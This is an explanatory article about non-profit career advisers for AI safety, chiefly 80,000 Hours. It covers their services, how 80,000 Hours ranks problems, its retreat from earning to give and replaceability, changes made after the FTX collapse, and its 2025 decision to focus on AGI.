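# Career advisers for AI safety and their track record

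## The career advisers that serve AI safety

Career advisers for AI safety are mostly non-profit organisations that help people find work reducing the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They publish guides, hold one-to-one calls and list vacancies, and a few also suggest candidates to employers. Their services are free to the people they advise. The largest adviser, 80,000 Hours, started in 2011 and is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. Smaller ones include Probably Good, Successif, AI Safety Quest and High Impact Professionals.

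AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Examples of such harm from 80,000 Hours include AI systems that seek power against human interests, extreme concentration of power, and biological threats that AI makes worse. Much of the concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable intellectual work about as well as people. Some people in the field do technical research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Others write policy, run organisations or explain the subject to the public. 80,000 Hours estimates that the whole field employs only a few thousand people.

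Newcomers seek advice partly because such a small field is hard to understand from outside. Successif's *Challenges from career transitions*, which draws on sessions with more than 200 mid-career and senior professionals, lists not knowing where to start among the most common obstacles. Many of these professionals also believed they had to become technical experts before applying for anything. Competition is another reason, since a single post can attract hundreds of applicants. Interest has also grown quickly. Kairos, a non-profit that trains people for the field, received 6,000 applications for one round of its research programme in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

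### Effective altruism and the terms the advisers use

Most of these advisers came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Successif began as EA Pathfinder, the founders of Probably Good also co-founded Effective Altruism Israel, and 80,000 Hours belonged to the charity Effective Ventures until April 2025. In the movement's 2024 survey, which 80,000 Hours (2025) cites in its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved. Respondents had already joined EA, so the figure doesn't show how many 80,000 Hours readers go on to join, and the organisation describes its audience as much wider than the movement.

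In EA usage, a *cause* is a problem that one might devote a career to, such as AI risk, global health or animal welfare. A *cause-neutral* person or organisation chooses causes only by how much good can be done, and so may still work on just one. 80,000 Hours describes itself as cause-neutral because it concentrates on AI only while it ranks AI first, and would change its focus if that ranking changed. A *broad* adviser helps people across many causes. Some people use "cause neutral" in a sense closer to "broad". For example, a representative of High Impact Professionals, replying to Successif's introduction of itself, used it to mean that the organisation favours no particular cause.

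Career advisers also use the EA term *earning to give*, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The practice was long associated with 80,000 Hours, whose second career guide, in 2023, discussed the fraudulent crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale about earning to give.

*Counterfactual* is the hardest of the terms to apply. An adviser's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the adviser. Suppose an engineer joins an AI safety institute after a call with an adviser. If she had applied before the call, it may have changed nothing. If she had never heard of the institute, the call may have changed her career, but the gain to AI safety is small if the institute would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good.

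80,000 Hours ran into this problem with its headhunting service, which gives hiring managers lists of promising candidates. Its 2025 review counts 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it was not otherwise considering and who had not applied by another route. The review says these roles would otherwise likely have stayed empty, but its criteria cannot show that, because they only exclude candidates the employer would have found anyway.

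### The organisations

80,000 Hours serves English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, whom it considers unusually able and open to thinking impartially about doing good. Since early 2025 it has focused its proactive effort on AGI. The organisation grew from the equivalent of 14.7 full-time staff and contractors in 2020 to 36.8 in 2024, while its yearly costs rose from $3.15 million to $10.38 million. About $3 million of the 2024 spending went on marketing, which it has since decided to cut to about $1 million a year. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, it reached 50 primary staff in early 2026. Twelve of them, about a quarter, work in career services, which combines advising, the job board and headhunting. Another 17 make the podcast, videos and website, and 15 work in operations.

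Probably Good gives broad careers advice. *Introducing Probably Good* (Nevo and Nevo, 2020) announced the organisation in November 2020, after 80,000 Hours had published a list of gaps in the careers advice available to people who want to do good. The Nevo brothers wanted to help people whose values or circumstances did not fit 80,000 Hours' priorities. They also thought Probably Good might come to work as a "router", helping people with their first decisions and then sending them on to specialists. In *Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service*, Probably Good opened its calls to people at any career stage and with interests in many causes.

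The organisation has changed a good deal since late 2024, when it won a grant from Coefficient Giving, the large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, to expand. *We grew ~10x last year* (Probably Good, 2026) reports that the founders moved to the board, a new executive director took over, and the organisation scrapped its old advising programme and rebuilt it almost from scratch with two new advisers. Its advisers also tried headhunting and workshops in a small part of their time, but it paused both to concentrate on advising.

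Successif, created in May 2022, serves people who already have careers, usually with at least five years of work experience. Its founders thought 80,000 Hours' material catered mostly to young people. At first Successif covered six areas, including AI, nuclear weapons and animal welfare. With *Join our AI program*, it reserved most one-to-one advising for people moving into AI work and offered other applicants group coaching and peer support. Its mentors support clients throughout the career change, including with self-doubt and guilt about leaving an employer. In 2026 it also offered the *AI Policy Strategy Fellowship (2026)*, a free 17-week course for professionals already in the field.

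AI Safety Quest is a volunteer organisation that offers newcomers "navigation calls", online office hours, and sessions where people form teams to study or work together. It asks each volunteer adviser to hold one to four 30-minute calls a week, according to the notice *Peer Advisor at AI Safety Quest*. The group has few resources. Its fundraising page had raised $5,100, and it was still looking for a volunteer webmaster when *Volunteer projects*, a list of AI safety projects that need help, included it.

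High Impact Professionals also works with experienced people, and it encourages them to donate as well as to change jobs. In the early 2020s, Successif understood High Impact Professionals' main work to be helping employees raise money through their companies. High Impact Professionals now runs a directory of people looking for high-impact jobs and the Impact Accelerator Program, in which professionals draw up a career plan and work through it in groups. It did this work in 2025 with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff and a large network of volunteers, then hired two directors for 2026.

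| Adviser | Whom it serves | Main services | Size | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, founded 2011 | Students and professionals, mostly 18–45; focus on AI | Website, podcast, videos, calls, job board, headhunting | 50 primary staff; costs of $10.38M in 2024 | Active and hiring |
| Probably Good, founded 2020 | All career stages, many causes | Guides, newsletter, calls, job board | Two advisers hired since the relaunch | Active; headhunting and workshops paused |
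| Successif, founded 2022 | Experienced professionals moving into AI work | Repeated advising, workshops, peer groups, training | More than 200 professionals advised | Active |
| AI Safety Quest | Newcomers to AI safety | Short calls, team-forming sessions, office hours | Volunteers only | Active |
| High Impact Professionals | Experienced professionals, any cause | Group programme, talent directory, giving pledges | 1.6 full-time staff in 2025 | Active and growing |

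Many smaller services exist beside these five. Bryce Robertson, who credits a call with 80,000 Hours for much of his route into his own job, works on AISafety.com, a site that collects resources for newcomers. Robertson (2025), in *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to*, introduced a directory there because many people who wanted to enter the field did not know that advisory calls existed. By March 2026 the directory, *Advisors*, had 22 entries, 19 of them active. Four of the active entries offer other kinds of help, such as legal guidance for researchers or support with grants. The remaining career services, apart from the five above, are these:

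| Service | Whom it serves | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | People who want to reduce risks of suffering on an astronomical scale | Active |
| Collective Action for Existential Safety | People unsure how to help prevent existential catastrophe | Active |
| Consultants for Impact | Consultants | Active |
| Effective Thesis | Students planning research | Active, in reduced form |
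| Impact Academy | Experienced professionals moving into AI safety | Active |
| Impactful Government Careers | People in or entering the UK government | Active |
| Magnify Mentoring | People from under-represented backgrounds | Active |
| Safe AI Germany | Mid-career and senior professionals in Germany | Active |
| Søren Elverlin | People with unusual backgrounds or skills | Active |
| Upgradable | People who want to lead unusually impactful lives | Active |
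| Arkose | Experienced machine-learning professionals | Closed |
| Nonlinear | People thinking of founding an AI safety organisation | Inactive |
| Charity Entrepreneurship's career advice | Prospective founders and start-up staff | Inactive |

An active adviser may offer less than it once did. Effective Thesis paused its own coaching for lack of money and now relies on external coaches, though it also invites students to an eight-week group programme (*Applications are open*).

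Arkose is the clearest example of an adviser that closed. Its staff wrote to researchers who had published at the main machine-learning conferences to offer them a call, and spoke with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. Arkose then shut because none of the major funders it approached would support it, and they gave its staff almost no explanation. Of the participants who gave feedback straight after the call, 78% thought it had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Only about half gave feedback, so this figure may overstate how much the calls helped.

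Organisations that survive also stop and restart individual services. 80,000 Hours ran headhunting from 2018 until January 2021, paused it when early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective, and resumed it in 2023 as AI safety jobs multiplied. Kairos, a related organisation that does not offer general career advice, has grown partly by taking over other groups' training programmes, including SPAR, the research programme that received 6,000 applications.

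### From an article to a job

80,000 Hours can take a person from first learning about AI risk to an employer's shortlist. People usually start with an article, podcast episode or video. They may then subscribe to the newsletter and apply for a call with an adviser, who discusses their options and may introduce them to someone in the field. Afterwards they apply for vacancies on the job board, or a headhunter suggests them to a hiring manager. In late 2025 the organisation launched trial versions of two tools that link several of these steps. A user portal recommends jobs and tracks applications, and a chatbot called AdvisorBot helps people prepare for calls.

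In 2024, 80,000 Hours had 6.6 million website visits, its advisers held 1,317 calls, and it knew of 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity that year through its job board. It expects the true number of job-board placements to be up to three times as high. Dividing one figure by another would be misleading, because the website figure is for visits rather than people, and someone can use the job board without having read an article or had a call.

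The other advisers help at different stages of this sequence. Probably Good covers the stages from articles to job listings, but has paused its headhunting for employers. AI Safety Quest talks with newcomers who want to speak to a person, and refers them to courses, communities and projects. Successif advises professionals who are considering a move, and has offered to match them with employers. High Impact Professionals also starts with this group, and its directory connects them with employers. By the end of 2025, the directory listed more than 4,500 professionals and had served 290 organisations.

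Training programmes such as SPAR fill the gap between an advising call and a first job. Kairos is also testing Talent Commons, a shared database that would let organisations pass on the names of promising participants who consent. Such records matter to headhunters. De Santis writes in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that 80,000 Hours had more than 16,000 candidates in its own database in mid-2026, but about half of the people employers eventually hired for the roles it searched on had never been in it.

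### What an adviser has to do

An adviser has to decide which problems to recommend before it can give useful job advice, because its view on whether AI risk matters more than climate change or global poverty shapes all its advice. It also has to choose whether to specialise in AI or stay open to every cause.

The adviser must then take a position on *timelines*, which are estimates of how soon AGI or other transformative AI will arrive. Short timelines favour moving into the field now, while long ones leave time to build *career capital*, the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that raise what a person can do later. The adviser sets out its answers in written guides, including some for people who want to enter technical research, and adapts them to individuals on calls.

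Job boards and headhunting connect those people with employers. Advisers doing this work have to describe the job market honestly, which is difficult when employers complain of a *talent gap* (a shortage of suitable people rather than money) while applicants compete with hundreds of others for one post.

After advising people, a career adviser needs to find out whether the advice changed their careers. Advisers have counted *plan changes*, which are changes in a person's intended career that the person attributes to the adviser, though definitions have varied. They have also counted *placements*, where someone took a job, fellowship or similar post through the service. The adviser must also decide who gets its limited hours and persuade someone to pay for them.

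## Which problems to recommend: 80,000 Hours' advice on AI from 2011 to 2024

80,000 Hours thinks the choice of problem may matter more than any other decision for how much good a career does. AI did not always come first in its ranking of problems. In the early years many people knew the organisation mainly for earning to give, and its founders donated to global health charities. AI moved up the ranking from 2016, and the jobs that 80,000 Hours recommended changed too.

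### How the ranking works

The method estimates how much good one more person or dollar would do if it went to a given problem. Coefficient Giving devised the original version, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford University. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the estimate has three parts:

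- *Scale* is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem.
- *Solvability* is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of current effort would solve.
- *Neglectedness* is how few people and dollars the problem already has. One extra person adds 1% to a field of 100 people but only 0.001% to a field of 100,000.

Multiplying a problem's scale, neglectedness and solvability gives the good that one extra person would do. Problems can differ by factors of thousands on each measure, so 80,000 Hours scores them logarithmically, with two more points meaning ten times as much. Adding the scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying the quantities. Scores run from 0 to 16 for scale, 0 to 12 for neglectedness and 0 to 8 for solvability.

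*Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (Wiblin, 2017) applied the method to AI risk in a *problem profile*, 80,000 Hours' term for a long article on one problem. Robert Wiblin estimated the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence in the next 100 years at between 1% and 10%. That gave 15 points for scale, since the rubric awards 14 for removing a 1% risk of extinction and 16 for removing a 10% risk. Spending of about $10 million a year gave 8 points for neglectedness. He thought doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%, which gave 4 points for solvability.

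The total score of 27 can be converted into an estimate of impact. If the risk of catastrophe is 3%, and doubling the effort would remove a hundredth of that risk, then adding one person to a field of 100 would lower the risk by about 0.0003 percentage points. 80,000 Hours advises readers not to rely on such absolute figures and uses the scores to compare problems.

For comparison, 80,000 Hours puts spending on global health at about $300 billion a year, which earns no points for neglectedness. The guide to the method does not score global health on the other two measures, so the table below uses the highest scores the rubrics allow.

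| Factor | AI risk: Wiblin's scores, 2017 | Global health: highest possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 | 16 |
| Neglectedness | 8 | 0 |
| Solvability | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 27 | 24 |

Global health could reach a total score of 24 only if solving it mattered as much as removing a 10% risk of extinction, and if doubling present spending would solve it completely. A more plausible scale score is 14, the rubric's score for ending extreme poverty. If doubling spending solved a tenth of the problem, solvability would be 6 and the total 20. AI risk would then lead by seven points, meaning that an extra person would do roughly 3,000 times as much good working on it as on global health. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when the gap is four points or more, and calls anything smaller a close call.

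There are good reasons to distrust a factor of 3,000. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that its method favours narrow problems over broad ones. Malaria alone, for example, would score higher than global health as a whole. The AI figure also counts only people who deliberately work on safety. 80,000 Hours adopted this rule when it revised the method, because accidental help had proved impractical to measure. A lower solvability score should in principle make up for the omission, but the size of the reduction is a guess.

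The scale score also depends on a moral view. 80,000 Hours is longtermist, meaning it treats helping future generations as a key moral priority. Its rubric counts removing a 1% risk of extinction as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. Someone who gives future people less weight would score AI lower.

In a 2020 student critique, *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, Sadoff objected that spending on AI development is a poor benchmark for whether safety work has enough money. This objection doesn't apply to the neglectedness score, which depends on safety spending alone. Sadoff's complaint that the cost of a hypothetical catastrophe can only be hypothetical is harder to answer. No data exist on how much a doubling of AI safety work reduces the risk, and if the true figure were 0.1% instead of 1%, AI would lose two points. 80,000 Hours itself doubts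 the largest gaps between its scores, because a very high score may be a mistake.

After ranking the problems, a person still has to compare roles. 80,000 Hours asks how much they could contribute in each role and how well it suits them. It scores *personal fit* from 0 to 4 on the same logarithmic scale, so an exceptional fit counts ten times as much as a reasonable one. Being exceptionally well suited to one problem and badly suited to another could therefore cancel a four-point gap between them, but not a seven-point gap. Fit matters most in research and entrepreneurship, where the best people achieve far more than the average, and less for someone who contributes through donations. The organisation also advises members of a large group to spread out over several problems so that they don't all work on the top one.

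### Earning to give and replaceability

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours with the philosopher William MacAskill. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd traces its origins to global health figures the founders came across in 2009. The best health treatments in poor countries did far more good per dollar than the average one, and Todd estimates that moving from a typical healthcare job in a rich country to the best global health work could multiply a person's impact a hundredfold. The founders began giving at least 10% of their incomes to effective health charities. Good charities already existed and could use more money, so it made sense for some people to earn money to donate.

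The organisation used an argument about *replaceability* to support earning to give over doing good directly through a job. Suppose a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had not taken the job, another surgeon would probably have performed most of them, so she saved fewer than 100 additional lives by taking it. But few people give away 30% of their income, so if a donor had not given that money, probably nobody else would have.

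Some early articles extended the idea to partly excuse harmful work. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* is about whether it is bad to become a banker if banking does harm. The reasoning was that the bank would hire someone else anyway, so a banker who donates might do little extra harm and a lot of extra good. The Wikipedia article *80,000 Hours* credits the piece to Sebastian Farquhar and cites a copy archived in August 2012.

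The organisation began to move away from both ideas within a few years. At a conference in San Francisco in August 2014, its staff found that many of the people who knew them best saw them mainly as advocates of earning to give. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, a public list that it maintained until early 2023, attributes this partly to the press's enthusiasm for the idea and partly to the organisation's own failure to make clear that it had other advice. It says this image put off people who would otherwise have been interested.

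In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours says it always thought only a minority of people should earn to give, which makes its original advice sound more moderate than it was. A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics research centre, reports that MacAskill admitted the heavy promotion of earning to give was "a marketing strategy". According to the same post, 80,000 Hours had also thought that earning to give was right for a large share of people, but MacAskill had changed his view and now recommended it to only a few.

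80,000 Hours corrected its position on replaceability in July 2015 and apologised. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) accepts that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks but denies that anyone knows how much smaller. It argues that an employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary, that the top candidate may be much better than the runner-up, and that a person who loses the post to someone else is free to do good elsewhere. It adds that a large harm would still be large even if true impact were half of what it appears to be.

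The author worried that the old argument had discouraged some people from taking jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours. Readers could now ask simpler questions: whether an organisation does valuable work, whether they would be good at the job, and whether it would build their career capital. The author still defended earning to give, but for different reasons: donors can move their money to whichever cause is most pressing, and some people are much better at earning money than at anything else.

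Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* reached a similar conclusion about employers in software and finance. Skilled technical workers are scarce, so a harmful firm may not be able to replace one who turns it down, which leaves it with fewer resources to do harm. This weakens the replaceability excuse most for the highly able graduates 80,000 Hours was advising, since they are the hardest to replace.

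### AI becomes a priority

The founders first came across the arguments about AI risk in 2009 and were sceptical, but became more concerned as they read more. Todd says they decided in 2016 that AI was the most likely source of the next change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The AI system AlphaGo had just beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go, much sooner than many experts had expected.

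In April 2016, 80,000 Hours released a problem profile on AI. The announcement, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), put total funding for work on the risk from AI at well under $10 million a year. It mainly recommended research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics on keeping an AI system's goals in line with human intentions, even if the system were much more intelligent than people.

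Wiblin's 2017 profile, which gave the scores above, placed AI in the first tier of problems. He estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked directly on AI safety, while companies and governments spent over 100 times as much on speeding up AI as on making it safe. Spending on safety had risen from $3 million in 2015 to an expected $9 million in 2017. He also cited a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists. Only 29 replied, and more than half of them saw a better-than-even chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2050.

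Wiblin aimed his main recommendation at people who could complete a PhD in computer science or a similar subject at one of the top 20 programmes, though he did not require such a background. He said the field had a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. In global health, by contrast, good charities could use more donations, so the move to AI also made earning to give less appealing. He recommended strategy and policy research to others, and mentioned support roles and publicity for people with less relevant skills. He warned that policy work could backfire, for example if someone encouraged an arms race by telling governments that AI offers a strategic advantage.

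Wiblin's case did not require certainty that dangerous AI was coming soon. Critics argued that human-level AI was far off, that it would arrive too gradually for any one system to become very powerful, or that controlling it would be easy. Wiblin compared safety work to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. He added that solving the problem of control might take a series of insights, each depending on the last, so an early start could matter even if the danger were 50 years away. Someone could accept all this and still decline to work on AI because they doubted that research would achieve much. Wiblin listed this objection and could not rule it out.

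To prepare the profile, Wiblin consulted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the donor Jaan Tallinn and several researchers. Most of the people he named already worked on AI safety or funded it. They were the obvious people to ask about a field of fewer than 100 people, but they had already decided that it mattered. The profile links to sceptics such as the economist Robin Hanson, but Wiblin does not name him among the people he consulted.

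Guidance for people outside technical research followed in June 2017, when *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017) set out the main career paths, what to study, where to apply and which topics most needed research. Miles Brundage was then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. A podcast episode from the same week, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), gave examples of questions people in these careers would work on, including who should decide when a smarter-than-human system is safe to use and whether countries need a treaty to prevent an arms race.

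In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours said it may have been inefficient to put so much into AI policy before the field's pioneers had settled how to describe it. Whenever staff tried to write publicly about AI policy, they ran into disputes about framing, and they published less than they had expected.

### Priority paths and the impression of an AI-only adviser

By the end of 2017, the organisation was steering readers towards *priority paths*, the careers it thought most valuable for people who shared its view of the top problems. It advised most of them to enter such a path directly or perhaps go to graduate school, and said consulting was rarely their best start.

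80,000 Hours was still learning who could succeed in these careers. In 2017, Wiblin suggested that a technical researcher should be able to get into one of the top 20 PhD programmes in machine learning. In early 2018, key people in AI safety told the organisation's staff that the standard should be the top three. 80,000 Hours settled on the top ten, without much confidence. Some people it had advised in 2017 were already following the older recommendation. It did not ask them to change course, and noted that graduate study in machine learning would also prepare them for policy, engineering or earning to give.

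80,000 Hours later widened its advice on policy with *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, which recommended that a significant number of people prepare for US government work relevant to the long-term effects of AI. The article drew on conversations with senior officials, federal employees and congressional staff.

Meanwhile, readers came to believe that 80,000 Hours cared about little except AI. In early 2020 Brenton Mayer, who later became interim chief executive, informally polled several highly engaged members of the effective altruism movement on what they thought its position was, then asked the staff for their actual views. The members thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to other work for the long-term future, two to five times as highly as the staff did. They also thought it wanted about twice as much of the movement's labour to go to AI as the staff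 did.

The organisation responded by publishing broader lists of problems and careers, and a podcast interview with the researcher Ben Garfinkel about concerns over the movement's focus on AI. It decided not to announce that most members of the movement should work on something else, because a similar article about earning to give had spread much more widely than intended and it still considered AI safety its top priority. Even these moderate steps may have gone too far, since by July 2022 80,000 Hours thought its recent articles had understated how important it believed AI to be.

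80,000 Hours published its next profile, Benjamin Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, on 29 August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. Hilton (2022) called it the organisation's longest and most detailed profile so far, and wrote it for people who had spent some time on the website but knew little about effective altruism. He expected substantial progress in AI within a few decades, perhaps to the point where machines outperform people at most or all tasks. He distinguished accidental harm, which might follow if researchers fail to solve technical safety problems, from harm that people cause deliberately or through worsening conflict between countries. He argued that some of these risks could be existential, meaning that they could end civilisation or permanently destroy its prospects.

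Public interest after ChatGPT changed the case for policy careers more than the case for treating AI as a priority problem. 80,000 Hours explains in *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* that attention from governments and the public may have created chances to reduce catastrophic risks through regulation. The article also warns that people in the field were still very uncertain about which policies would be best.

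### Avoiding harm after FTX

The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and US prosecutors later indicted its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried. 80,000 Hours had presented him as a model of earning to give, published a story about him and interviewed him on its podcast. It soon took down most references to him, and on 30 November removed links to his foundation, the FTX Future Fund (80,000 Hours, *Regarding the collapse of FTX*, 2022). It kept the story and the podcast page, with notes about the collapse, as a public record.

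In May 2023, 80,000 Hours (2023) listed changes it had made. Its article on earning to give now used Bankman-Fried as a negative example, and it was more sceptical of people who set out to become extremely rich in order to donate. It told readers to limit a plan's possible damage before pursuing its benefits. It added warnings about doing accidental harm and about actions that seem very wrong by ordinary moral standards, even for a supposedly greater good. It also cut back its language about doing the *most* good, began to vet its case studies more carefully, and put slightly less emphasis on joining the effective altruism movement.

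Staff thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried's readiness to maximise one goal at the expense of others had contributed to the decisions behind the collapse, but they didn't claim to have shown this. They also disagreed among themselves about some of the new wording. The 2015 article on replaceability had already given some of this advice, warning that harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation, and the articles on ambition had mentioned its risks. The collapse led the organisation to make these warnings more prominent.

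80,000 Hours removed founding a new project on a top problem from its priority paths for different reasons. The collapse had reduced the money available for new projects, which was part of the reason, and 80,000 Hours also thought so many had recently started that another would add less.

The second edition of the career guide followed later in the year, and *EA organization updates* (2023) listed it in September. 80,000 Hours said that the new edition focused more on avoiding harm and discussed Bankman-Fried in connection with earning to give. 80,000 Hours was also more open about its focus on existential risk, whereas the earlier printed book did not cover which problems the organisation considered most pressing. 80,000 Hours' *What you should know about our updated career guide* describes a new chapter on how the organisation's views had developed, and encourages readers to consider how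 a job would shape their character.

### What drove the changes

Some of these changes followed new information. AlphaGo's victory gave the founders a reason to expect faster progress, interviews with researchers led 80,000 Hours to change the entry standard for technical work, and Mayer's poll revealed a misunderstanding that staff could try to correct. New evidence had less to do with the retreat from replaceability. The person who wrote the 2015 correction had already written in a 2012 master's thesis that the importance of replaceability was highly uncertain. 80,000 Hours had known this for years but had sometimes given readers a simpler version, and the correction was delayed because its writer hoped to produce a fuller analysis.

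The influence of funders is harder to separate from that of evidence, because 80,000 Hours and its main sources of advice belong to the same small network. Holden Karnofsky, who led Coefficient Giving's early work on AI, argued in 2012 that developers could build AI as a passive tool. He later changed his mind, and in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* he announced that the grant-maker would make the subject a major priority, citing its importance, neglectedness and tractability, which are essentially the three criteria that 80,000 Hours uses. 80,000 Hours credits conversations with Karnofsky as the biggest reason it came to put more weight on personal fit. Its current problem list relies mainly on advice from researchers and advisers in effective altruism, AI and existential risk, including Coefficient Giving and Forethought, a research group that MacAskill set up.

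80,000 Hours does not attribute AI's rise in its rankings to any grant, and Todd's account begins with arguments the founders heard from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. But when 80,000 Hours and a major funder agree that AI is the top priority, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached that view independently.

Audiences influenced the format of the advice more than the choice of problem. Around 2019, 80,000 Hours replaced its career guide with a more serious series called "key ideas", which it expected to suit people likely to change careers. It brought the guide back after finding that readers spent much less time on the site than it had predicted, and that people in its user survey who had changed careers were more likely to have found and used the old guide. The survey does not prove the guide worked better, because the guide had been available for longer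 and keen readers may have sought it out. 80,000 Hours aimed the new edition primarily at people aged 18 to 24.

Staff time often determined when readers learned of a change. In 2018 the organisation had hundreds of pages of old material and the equivalent of two full-time staff working on content, one of them mostly on the podcast. Its 2015 career quiz stayed online until 2020, although it often gave unhelpful results. As the team grew, its members also disagreed more. Hilton described the 2022 profile as primarily his own view, though the website director and the chief executive broadly agreed with its conclusions. In 2023 the director of the web team took on working out what should count as the organisation's view and whether it should have one.

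## Whether to specialise in AI or stay open to every cause

An adviser can rank AI first and still help people work on other problems. 80,000 Hours did so from 2016 until early 2025, publishing articles and podcast episodes on subjects such as pandemics and factory farming as well as AI. It then decided to put most of its new work into AI. Many of its admirers objected, including some who agreed that AI was the top problem.

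### The decision of March 2025

80,000 Hours announced the change on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 March 2025. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80000_Hours and Bowerman, 2025), the organisation and its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, wrote that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier. They considered the risks serious and thought fairly little work was being done to reduce them. They also saw a chance to influence how AGI turns out before laws and norms become fixed. Wiblin had already argued in 2017 that the stakes were high and the field tiny, but his argument didn't depend on when AGI would arrive, whereas the 2025 case added the belief that it might arrive soon.

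Their evidence for the date included a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, an analysis of how far companies can keep scaling up AI systems, and the opinions of people at leading AI companies. David Mathers, a forum user, objected that an AI system could meet the Metaculus question's conditions by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a model car and imitating a person, without showing that it could replace a human worker. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy for AGI and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. Staff used a definition from researchers at Google DeepMind, under which AGI performs at least as well as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Insiders' opinions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people at AI companies have a commercial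 interest in expecting fast progress.

80,000 Hours kept its existing articles and podcast episodes online, though it warned that it might promote those on subjects other than AI less. It also went ahead with a commercially published edition of its career guide. It judged new work by how much the work would help AI go better, and expected to publish no new articles that failed this test for the foreseeable future. The test allows some topics that sound unrelated to AI, such as defences against engineered pandemics, and could exclude an AI topic that makes little difference.

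The effect differed between programmes because covering other causes takes more time in some than in others. An article on nuclear weapons takes up time a writer could spend on AI, while adding a vacancy to a job board takes very little. Two weeks after the announcement, Bowerman described what each team expected to do. About 80% of podcast episodes would be about AI, up from about 40% over the previous two years. Advising would change less, since advisers already favoured applicants interested in AI, but other applicants would face a higher bar. Headhunting already concentrated on AI. The website would keep sending new visitors to the career guide, which starts from general principles, and might add a separate route for people who arrive interested in AI.

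80,000 Hours called the change a bet that might not pay off. It set a "reasonably high threshold" for reversing the change, and planned to work out which signs would show that the strategy was failing. Its examples were new information about the likely course of AI and about the organisation's ability to make a difference. It gave no figures, and the only date it mentioned was a plan to revisit its goals after 2025.

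### The strategy in 2026

Within a year, 80,000 Hours changed the date in its announcement, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. Until January 2026, the version on its own website referred to AGI by 2030. It now refers to AGI within the next decade. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours says it still finds 2030 plausible but thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before then, and gives neither period more than a 50% probability.

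The strategy stayed the same, which is defensible. Someone who starts retraining today has more time to contribute if AGI arrives in 2034 rather than 2029, so a modest delay doesn't clearly make AI a worse choice of problem. But it does weaken the case for hurrying, and it makes slower ways of recruiting people more attractive, including drawing them in with a different cause and introducing them to AI later.

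In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours describes the existential-scale problems that advanced AI may create as the world's most pressing "by a considerable margin". Its argument is much the same as in 2025: progress is rapid, highly capable systems could transform the world before anyone is ready, the stakes may include extinction, few people work on the problem, and institutions are still taking shape. The organisation expects AI that can do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks to exist by 2040, and perhaps much sooner. According to a footnote, it chose a deliberately conservative date so that the document would age well, and the date shouldn't be read as a further lengthening of its timelines.

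In its strategy, 80,000 Hours also repeats its claim to be cause-neutral. Larks, a forum user, defended that claim in 2025 by pointing out that 80,000 Hours had never tried to cover every cause and had always left out opera and beach cleaning. Arden Koehler, who led the website team, argued that any organisation needs an intermediate goal that stands in for doing good, and that 80,000 Hours had only switched from one such goal, career changes in several causes, to another, helping people make AGI go well.

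This answers the charge of inconsistency, but outsiders can't easily check whether 80,000 Hours would switch if its ranking of problems changed. It has stopped nearly all its research into careers outside AI, so it will learn less about the alternatives. Its staff may also become harder to redirect. Caleb, a forum user who supported the change, expected it to help the organisation hire people who know and care a great deal about AI. Such people would have less reason to stay if it later chose another focus.

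### The objections and the replies

Some supporters had worried that effective altruism organisations would react too slowly to AI, and others admired the organisation for publicly acting on its beliefs. But the two highest-scoring comments on the announcement expressed disappointment.

Rockwell, a forum user, found 80,000 Hours' new direction valuable but wanted the old version to exist as well. 80,000 Hours had spent 13 years building up its advice, its search ranking and its readers' trust, and Rockwell doubted that smaller projects could replace it soon. Many people had first come across effective altruism through it. Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago, said his group ended its introductory course by asking participants to apply for an 80,000 Hours call. He thought the group would probably stop doing this, because it had presented the calls as a source of advice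 on all kinds of careers.

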